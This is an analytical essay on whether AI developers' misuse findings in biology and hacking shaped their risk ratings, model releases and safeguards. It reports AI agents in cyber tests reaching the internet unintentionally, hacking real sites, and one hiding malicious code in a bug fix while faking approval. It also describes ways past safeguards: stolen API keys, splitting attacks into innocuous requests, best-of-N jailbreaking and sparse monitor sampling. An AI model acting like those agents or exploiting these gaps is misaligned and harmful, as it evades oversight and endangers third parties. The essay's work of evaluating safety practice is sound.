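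Sending refused requests to another company's model can limit how much the classifiers reduce overall risk. Anthropic said in February that its "very low" rating described both the risk its own models added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The platform's developers had evidently found a competitor with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's classifier still limited the risk added by Anthropic's own models, but the researchers may have obtained much the same help elsewhere.

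The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to review scientific literature, plan experiments and analyse data. Anthropic says its classifiers confined this work to its weakest models. The researcher's choice of models supports this claim. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, which also had only baseline protections. But the researcher might have chosen Haiku because it was cheap. A record of blocked attempts on stronger models would be more convincing evidence.

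This case also tests the February claim that the weaker models give little help even without classifiers. The researcher received the kind of sustained assistance that Anthropic thought a novice would need. Anthropic's investigators judged the help mainly clerical and said these models can't perform expert-level biology. Their judgement supports the inability case, although it concerns an expert who already had a laboratory and needed different help from a novice. Someone with no training might gain more from the same models.

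### What the classifiers let through

The poxvirus, venom and toxin projects met little or no resistance because Anthropic had not designed its classifiers to stop them. The classifiers are meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These cases therefore show how much sensitive research falls outside that task, but not that the classifiers failed at it.

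In the poxvirus case, one customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the reseller's account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who assumed the account belonged to one person would have seen a confusing mixture of projects, and a classifier that assessed each request separately could not have detected that the grant application came from a state-linked laboratory.

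Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country would not have broken those rules, and the classifiers would presumably have let most of the work through. The bans are therefore evidence that Anthropic can enforce its geographical restrictions, at least eventually, but not much evidence that it can identify dangerous biology.

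### Scientists instead of novices

The argument about known weapons concerns novices, but the people in these cases were scientists, most of them linked to state programmes or institutions, and several had access to specialised laboratories. A novice who needs weeks of basic instruction has different questions and will probably give different warning signs. Even if Claude had helped all five researchers a great deal, Anthropic would have learned little about how often novices try to make known weapons or how far they get.

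The cases bear more directly on the argument about new weapons, which concerns threat actors that are well-resourced teams with expert members. In February Anthropic based that part of its threat model largely on a US State Department report about secret weapons programmes. The cases add evidence that state-linked scientists want to use American AI models for sensitive research and will make some effort to get access to them. They don't show that any of these scientists belonged to a weapons programme.

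The cases also broadly agree with the expert tests reported in February. Claude saved researchers time by reading papers, analysing data and drafting documents, which is what the experts meant by a force multiplier. By September, however, Anthropic was describing help that ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". The poxvirus application is the clearest example of the latter, since Opus 5 proposed the hypothesis as well as writing the text. However, a fluent application produced in an hour doesn't show whether the hypothesis was any good.

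Case evidence could also improve this threat model's estimates. According to thezvi, the August report estimates that each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make a new weapon, and that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success. A successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk per actor of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Thezvi also reports overall estimates of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the risk from ten actors.

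Thezvi considers several of these figures too low and asks how many threat actors there are. Anthropic's investigators could help answer this. If they found good reason to include twenty programmes instead of ten, the estimate would double. They would first need a way to separate weapons programmes from legitimate research, because counting all 35 projects from the 30-day search would greatly exaggerate the number of attempts.

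### Why the rating for known weapons rose

Anthropic found most of these cases early enough to use them in its August risk report:

- In May 2026 it investigated the chikungunya platform, discovered the bird flu researcher, and banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases.
- On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.
- On 15 July the period covered by the August risk report ended.
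- On 7 August it relaxed Fable's biology safeguards.
- On 14 August it published the risk report, and on 10 September the threat report.

The poxvirus case probably came too late for the August assessment. It involved Opus 5, and HLTH (2026) reported in June that Fable was still passing sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8.

The August report raised the rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic applied the higher rating to February as well. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes this change to a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed when it wrote the first report. (The misalignment rating rose too, but Anthropic linked that to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

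The gap affected contractors who talk to Claude and rate its answers for training. The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. By comparison, the February report described one life sciences company that could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and Anthropic had a vetting process for exemptions.

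Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novices in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job testing its models for harmful answers. That person would have had no classifier to get past, so the rarity of jailbreaks would not have mattered. The gap therefore undermined the second step of the February argument and made the third and fourth irrelevant for these users.

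Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and staff had written on these platforms during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both beneficial and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring, but how much so depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 missed harmful requests in such a large collection.

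A few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it for models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this through an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Like the operator's quick return in the chikungunya case, the incident shows that a strong classifier is of limited use if people can bypass it.

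Anthropic found no clear misuse and thought it very unlikely that the contractor gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It still raised the rating, because discovering the missing safeguard made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Earlier evidence about capability had not raised the rating. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it kept the "very low but not negligible" rating, according to hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*.

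### Whether the August report used the cases

Neither The Next Web nor thezvi mentions any of the five cases in their detailed accounts of the August report. Both discuss the contractor gap and the stolen access to Mythos Preview, and thezvi goes through the biological chapter section by section. Both could have missed a brief reference, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report. But if the cases had been a main reason for either weapons rating, at least one account would probably have mentioned them.

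Anthropic may have had good reason to leave the cases out of the rating for known weapons. The contractor gap showed that one of the argument's premises was false for 50,000 people. The chikungunya and bird flu cases gave some support to that premise for ordinary users, and the other cases concerned research that the classifiers did not cover. An assessor who considered all the cases carefully might still have based the new rating on the gap alone. But the operator's return within days was relevant to how well Anthropic's protections hold up against persistent users, so the discussion of safeguards should have included it.

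Leaving the cases out of the assessment of new weapons is harder to justify. That rating stayed at "low", again with substantial uncertainty, as Webull reported, but Anthropic had revised the threshold in May. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, even if it could not replace scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the February threshold.

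Thezvi regards replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording ignores other ways an AI model could help. The five cases illustrate this concern because none of the researchers appears to have used Claude as a substitute for a leading specialist. They used it to work faster, which could still make an expert team more dangerous. The cases would have been useful evidence on how much this kind of help matters, whichever threshold Anthropic applied.

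### The restrictions on Fable 5

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic gave two main reasons for Fable's unusually strict biology safeguards. It said its tests showed that Fable could give a malicious user significant uplift, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It did not mention any cases involving its own users.

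The September threat report gives a similar explanation. It says Anthropic's older models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the company could no longer say this confidently about its newer ones. The report describes the Fable restrictions as a precaution because of this uncertainty. It presents the five cases as evidence, which tests can't provide, that people might actually use such capabilities. Anthropic's investigators knew about four of the cases before Fable came out on 9 June, so those cases could have influenced the decision to restrict it. The public record supports only the weaker conclusion that Anthropic restricted Fable because of its capabilities and cited the cases afterwards.

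The cases did not stop Anthropic from relaxing the restrictions either. Since the August update, Fable has passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Most of the newly permitted requests concern health and education, while requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the less capable model. Keeping these restrictions is consistent with the lesson of the five cases, which all fall within those fields.

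When a request is blocked on Fable, Opus 5, the model that drafted the poxvirus application, answers it instead. Anthropic considers this safe enough because Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable and can't give a malicious user as much help. The poxvirus case shows that Opus 5 can still give an expert a good deal of help. A safety case for Fable would therefore also need evidence about the risk from Opus 5.

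### The call for trusted access

In September Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through trusted access, meaning programmes that give vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. It argued that a classifier can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions from technical questions, so the developer needs to know who is asking and where they work. It also needs some record of what they asked. (In June Anthropic had announced that it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026).)

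The venom and toxin cases are good examples of the problem, but Anthropic adopted its solution earlier and was already vetting users for exemptions from its classifiers in May 2025. At the June launch of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, selected biology researchers already had access to Mythos, and Anthropic planned a broader trusted access programme for it. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. The cases may have affected how Anthropic designed these checks, but they can't have been the original reason for them.

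Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification programme through which life scientists can now apply for the advanced capabilities of a newer model. Such checks should make it harder for someone hiding behind a reseller to use the strongest models for biology. They would have done little about the poxvirus application, because that researcher needed only an account in somebody else's name and Opus 5, which was available to the general public.

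## Whether cyber misuse changed ratings, releases or safeguards

Most of the misuse that developers have documented in detail is hacking, so threat reports should be most likely to influence formal decisions in this area. The table lists the main public decisions on cyber risk since 2025 and the grounds each company gave. Some of the grounds are incidents that a company's own models caused during tests or training, which are not misuse because no malicious customer was involved.

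| Date | Company | Decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Chose hacking tests by studying real attacks that involved AI | Observed misuse |
| During 2025 | Google DeepMind | Reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Gemini 3 Pro, had reached its alert level for hacking but not the threshold | Tests |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time | Tests and precaution |
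| April 2026 | Anthropic | Gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Tests |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public with extra cyber safeguards | Tests |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Required 30-day data retention for its most capable models | Capability and observed misuse |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training and began rewriting its framework | Early signs of Astra's capability; a break-in by one of its own models |
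| August 2026 | Anthropic | Raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" | Incidents in cyber tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity | Evidence of capability |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber tiers | Tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |

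Microsoft has no row because it appears not to have published a comparable decision. Its framework covers hacking, and its investigators see more attacks than anyone else's, but OpenAI makes many of the advanced models Microsoft sells and rates them itself. Microsoft's threat findings have more visibly affected its security products and legal action, such as the case against Storm-2139.

The timing of these decisions explains part of the pattern. Companies usually rate a model before releasing it, when no customer has had a chance to misuse it. Any evidence of customer misuse must therefore come from earlier models, and someone has to argue that it applies to the new one.

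### Anthropic's cyber tiers

Neither of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports has a chapter on hacking. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under its Frontier Compliance Framework instead. The blogger thezvi finds it odd to leave hacking out of the core threat models, but accepts that there is an argument for it if hacking alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to rud.is, the August report still discusses cyber risk repeatedly, in its passages on monitoring, distillation, data retention and the security of the models.

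The formal cyber rating appears in the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of the same model. Fable, which is open to the public, has more safeguards than Mythos, which is for vetted users. A model is rated Tier 1 if it gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access.

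Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It added that the model was getting closer to Tier 2, but that it had yet to see novel offensive capability. The card reports four capability tests, all run without safeguards:

- In ExploitBench, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs.
- In a test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for checking open-source software, it had to find a flaw in up-to-date code and work out how to exploit it. It reached the top grade on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.
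- In a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, it wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5 managed 131.
- In ExploitGym, which contains 869 real flaws, it exploited more of them than Mythos 5 did.

The misuse cases that Anthropic published nine days later are relevant to both parts of the Tier 2 definition. The Changsha group had used Claude to help confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and other attackers had left agents to work for hours with little supervision. These cases don't put any model in Tier 2, because people still chose the targets and Anthropic found no entirely novel technique. But they would have helped an assessor judge how far away Tier 2 was, and the card's cyber chapter doesn't mention them. Anthropic (2026) found the misuse on models less capable than Mythos 5.1, so the cases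 suggest a minimum for that model's capabilities.

### What the capability tests left out

In its September threat report, Anthropic sees more risk in attackers using AI throughout an attack than in AI developing exploits at scale, which it notes is the focus of many commentators. It says using AI throughout lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Yet all four capability tests in the September system card measure how well a model finds or exploits software flaws.

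Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They found that 84.4% used Claude to help avoid detection and 55.9% used it to collect data from compromised machines. None of the four tests directly measures either skill. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates broke in mostly with exposed passwords and keys. A new model could make such extortion much easier without scoring any higher at exploiting browsers.

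Anthropic's tests of its safeguards are much closer to what attackers do. In one, an AI attacker tries to get a protected model to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom, stealing data in bulk or controlling hacked machines. The attacker can call the model up to 400 times. It learns when a request has been blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on this test.

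Outside testers also used methods seen in the misuse cases. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the goal. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

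Real attackers also split up their work and switch between models. Anthropic doesn't say whether the threat reports influenced these tests or the testers reached the same ideas independently. Either way, the tests give a better idea of how an attacker would use Fable than the tests behind the cyber tier do.

A similar gap affects influence operations. The compliance framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic's main policy does not. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the upper tier's range. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Its investigators had nine cases of influence operations with real audiences. Those cases measure reach better than persuasion, but Anthropic could have used them to check whether the simulation resembled what real operators do.

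### Holding back the Mythos models

Anthropic's most restrictive release decision was also based on tests. It limited the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to partners in Project Glasswing, which aimed to secure important software before attackers gained similar tools. According to rud.is, pre-release evaluations had shown a meaningful leap in offensive hacking ability. Anthropic published the evidence and kept Mythos-class models from general release until it had the safeguards for Fable 5.

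Guru and colleagues offer some evidence that misuse played a part. They list Glasswing as one way Anthropic uses their analysis of banned accounts to inform its safeguards. The analysis covers activity up to March 2026, so the investigators would have known about most of it before Glasswing began in April. However, they say the project's purpose is to learn what a new model can do before threat actors can use it, which depends on a forecast about capability. Misuse of older models makes that forecast more worrying because it shows that people are waiting to use newer ones.

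The later release of Fable depended on its classifiers. A probe, which reads patterns in the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead. Because the classifiers fired consistently in the hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8.

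This argument makes the risk from Fable depend on the risk from Opus 4.8, with Fable adding little if Opus 4.8 is safe enough. Attackers used Opus models in some of the operations in the September threat report, and real misuse is among the best evidence of how dangerous an available model is. The cases are therefore directly relevant to Anthropic's comparison, even though none involved Fable. A fuller argument would include how much serious misuse of Opus 4.8 Anthropic has found and how much it thinks it has missed.

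Misuse cases could also have informed a change that made Fable 5.1 more permissive. Fable 5.1 lets anyone use it to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 restricted, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. The French-speaking activist's attack on WordPress is an exception, because anyone can read WordPress's open-source code. The case is a reason to check how often attackers choose open-source targets, but it doesn't show that the change was a mistake, because the activist also needed a working exploit, and Anthropic still intends to block help with that.

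### Why the misalignment rating rose

Incidents involving hacking changed a formal rating in August 2026, but the rating was for misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their makers' intentions. In April, Anthropic had rated this risk as very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. The August risk report raised the overall rating to "low".

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, found that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest dated from April. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and real websites were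 hacked in three incidents.

The UK government's AI Security Institute then found more incidents in 122 runs of one hacking challenge. It ran the challenge between 25 and 28 July on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. rud.is counts 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change.

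Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but cautiously raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. The August report covers developments up to 15 July, yet Anthropic discovered its own incidents on 23 July and the institute's tests came after that. Anthropic was therefore willing to use later evidence that it considered important enough. The cut-off can't fully explain why the report contains so little about malicious users, many of whom Anthropic had investigated by then.

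A better explanation is that Anthropic had argued in writing that expected harm from known misalignment was low and that it would probably catch dangerous behaviour, and the incidents gave reason to doubt both claims. According to rud.is, they all took place in traffic of which Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, the chance that the monitor would check even one request in a run of 100 is about 18%. Anthropic's risk reports contain no comparable claims about criminals using Claude to hack, so there was no rating for the theft of data from dozens of organisations to change.

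In the September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. The person who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 and the operators of GTG-1002 both relied on such claims. Anthropic left the misalignment rating at "low" because it saw no significant increase over Mythos 5. That is reasonable for a threat model about an AI system with aims of its own, but it means that a weakness attackers have repeatedly exploited became somewhat worse without affecting any rating in the risk reports.

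### Thirty-day data retention

Anthropic's change to its customer data rules is the best evidence that observed misuse changed a formal decision. On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering business customers zero data retention by default for Fable, Mythos and any later models it considers similarly capable. It now keeps their prompts and Claude's answers for 30 days. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

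Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each version has a 1 in 200 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 92%. A classifier that looks at each request separately could stop nearly all of them and still miss the one that succeeds. A record of the whole series would make the attempt obvious.

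Anthropic's other examples are "state-sponsored espionage or data extortion campaigns", the two kinds of operation described in its most prominent threat reports of 2025. Anthropic doesn't name those cases on the page or say that it had caught such campaigns by looking across requests.

According to rud.is, the August risk report cites observed misuse. Its second reason for retention is that attackers may take over a customer's account or API key and use it against the customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks in production and caught several of them only by examining many requests over time. If this account is accurate, the misuse was direct evidence for the safeguard, because investigators had found attacks that were missed when requests were checked one at a time.

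Experience of misuse helped to justify keeping records as a safeguard, but capability determined which models the rule covers. It applies only to Anthropic's most capable models, although the misuse in the September threat report involved weaker, older ones. Eligible customers can still have zero data retention with those older models. If a thief steals such a customer's key and uses it with Opus, Anthropic may have no conversation to examine afterwards.

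Anthropic has since relaxed the rule under pressure from customers with strict privacy obligations. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said in August that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data on infrastructure the customers control. Anthropic would supply the automated monitoring. OpenAI had described similar technology the day before. Douglas said both companies considered it responsible to monitor across requests, because unusual activity is easier to detect over hours or days.

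Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. But the limit to internal applications doesn't prevent key theft. While the exemption lasts, someone who stole an exempt customer's key could use one of Anthropic's strongest public models without leaving the record that retention was meant to provide.

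### OpenAI's ratings and pauses

OpenAI moved to a higher cyber rating even though its investigators had found, in an October 2025 threat report, that attackers were gaining efficiency but no new capabilities. In December the company warned that it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. It cited its best score in capture-the-flag competitions, which had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

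On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end, and described the rating as a precaution. It therefore gave more weight to its tests and to caution than to the more reassuring evidence from misuse. This was sensible, because attackers' limited success with older models was weak evidence about what they could do with a much stronger one.

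OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside the model. The programme gives security professionals who verify their identity easier access to capabilities that could also help an attacker. At the launch, OpenAI described threat intelligence as one of the safeguards, along with safety training and automated monitoring. It was therefore part of the case for releasing the model safely, not the reason for the "High" rating.

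The same is true of OpenAI's decisions later in 2026. It paused work twice, both times after its own models' behaviour. In August it paused some reinforcement learning after the break-in at Hugging Face. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" between the two pauses, it was assessing what the model could do.

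OpenAI and Anthropic made their most visible changes of the summer in response to similar events. An incident in a company's own laboratory is hard to dismiss because the company knows which model was involved, has the complete record and can't attribute the result to a skilled criminal. Threat reports often have gaps on all of these points, which justifies giving their cases less weight but not leaving them out.

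### Google's use of misuse to choose tests

Google has done the most to build observed misuse into its formal assessments. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) starts from Google Threat Intelligence Group's catalogue of more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks and uses it to identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service.

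They then divided each kind of attack into stages and looked for bottlenecks, where an attacker needs scarce skill, a lot of time or a lot of money, because AI can help attackers most there. If writing a convincing e-mail takes ten minutes and getting through the network takes three weeks, a model that writes e-mails instantly saves only ten minutes, while one that halves the time spent in the network saves about ten days. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges they had developed, covering stages from gathering information to exploiting flaws and writing malware. They concluded that current models alone were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

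An assessor can use the catalogue to decide which skills to test, even though it can't show how often attacks happen. The tests then show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Searching for bottlenecks also reduces a bias in the catalogue. Attackers rarely use AI for tasks it does badly, so a list of common uses would leave out the stages where a better model could make the most difference.

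The catalogue can still become outdated. Rodriguez and colleagues published their work before the extortion of 17 organisations and the espionage campaign of November 2025, in which much of the danger came from linking the stages of an attack. A model that does moderately well on separate challenges could still be very useful to someone who has built software to link those stages. Google would need to revise the seven attack types as its investigators find new ones, and its 2026 threat reports contain plenty of material for such a revision.

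Google made the tests part of its formal process. Its safety reports for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro use a set of "key skills" challenges that grew out of this work. Both models reached Google DeepMind's alert level for hacking without reaching the threshold itself. Those results were based on the scores, so observed misuse affected the ratings indirectly, by shaping what Google measured.

Anthropic could do something similar with its 832 accounts by testing how well new models move through a victim's network and connect the steps of an attack, two skills that distinguished the most dangerous users. ExploitBench and the other capability tests in the September system card do not cover either skill.

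### Formal documents published after threat reports

If threat findings regularly informed Anthropic's assessments, traces of them should appear in later documents. Anthropic published its first risk report in February, three months after it disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, but the report has no cyber chapter where it could discuss what the campaign meant for risk.

The study of 832 accounts appeared on 3 June 2026, ten weeks before the August risk report. That report again had no cyber chapter, but it referred to attacks seen in production to justify a safeguard, the retention rule, rather than a rating.

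The system card of 1 September came 90 days after the study. Its cyber chapter does not name the study or any operation that Anthropic had disrupted, though the card lists threat intelligence among its protections in the discussion of chemical and biological weapons. The cyber chapter does include data from real use. Anthropic sampled Claude traffic about finding flaws, sorted the samples with a language model, and measured how much of the defensive and the riskier work its classifiers blocked. It did the same with purely defensive coding, where Fable 5.1 blocked far less than Fable 5.

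Anthropic can therefore use evidence from its platform in a system card. These samples helped it show that the safeguards interfere less with honest customers, which is commercially valuable. It could also run the transcripts of disrupted attacks through the new classifiers and report how early the classifiers would have intervened.

### What the developers say they changed

Anthropic would answer much of this by saying that it uses its findings to improve its safeguards, where they do the most good. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover their associated behaviour. It was also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps alone or decide where to go next in a network. Its most capable models now block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and security professionals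 can apply to a verification programme for work that the safeguards would otherwise restrict.

These claims are specific and fit the rest of the evidence. The new safeguards block ransomware and data theft, which are also among the tasks in Anthropic's robustness test. The company trained its cyber classifiers mainly on long agentic tasks because it believes these make widespread abuse possible, a conclusion its threat reports also support. Google makes a similar claim about Gemini.

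The companies haven't shown how much the changes helped. In the September card, Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on a test of how many harmful cyber requests they catch. That may mean that the safeguards are excellent or that the test has become too easy, and the test can't show any further improvement. A test that used only attacks discovered by investigators after the classifiers had finished training would be more informative, because otherwise Anthropic might be testing the classifiers on examples they had already learned.

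When a company strengthens its safeguards, its formal risk assessment should eventually change too. If it improved a classifier because criminals got past the old one, its earlier risk estimate was probably too low, at least for the period before the fix. Anthropic applied this reasoning to biological weapons when it revised its February rating after discovering the contractor gap. It hasn't published a similar revision for hacking, although several of its cases involved attackers who used Claude for weeks.

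Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether misuse influenced ratings in private, because of redactions and unpublished reviews. The retention rule shows how easily such influence can go unnoticed. Anthropic's explanation to customers mentions espionage and extortion only as examples of what retention could reveal. Anthropic states in a 186-page risk report that it had already caught attacks this way. If it had published only the customer page, outsiders would have had no sign of this.
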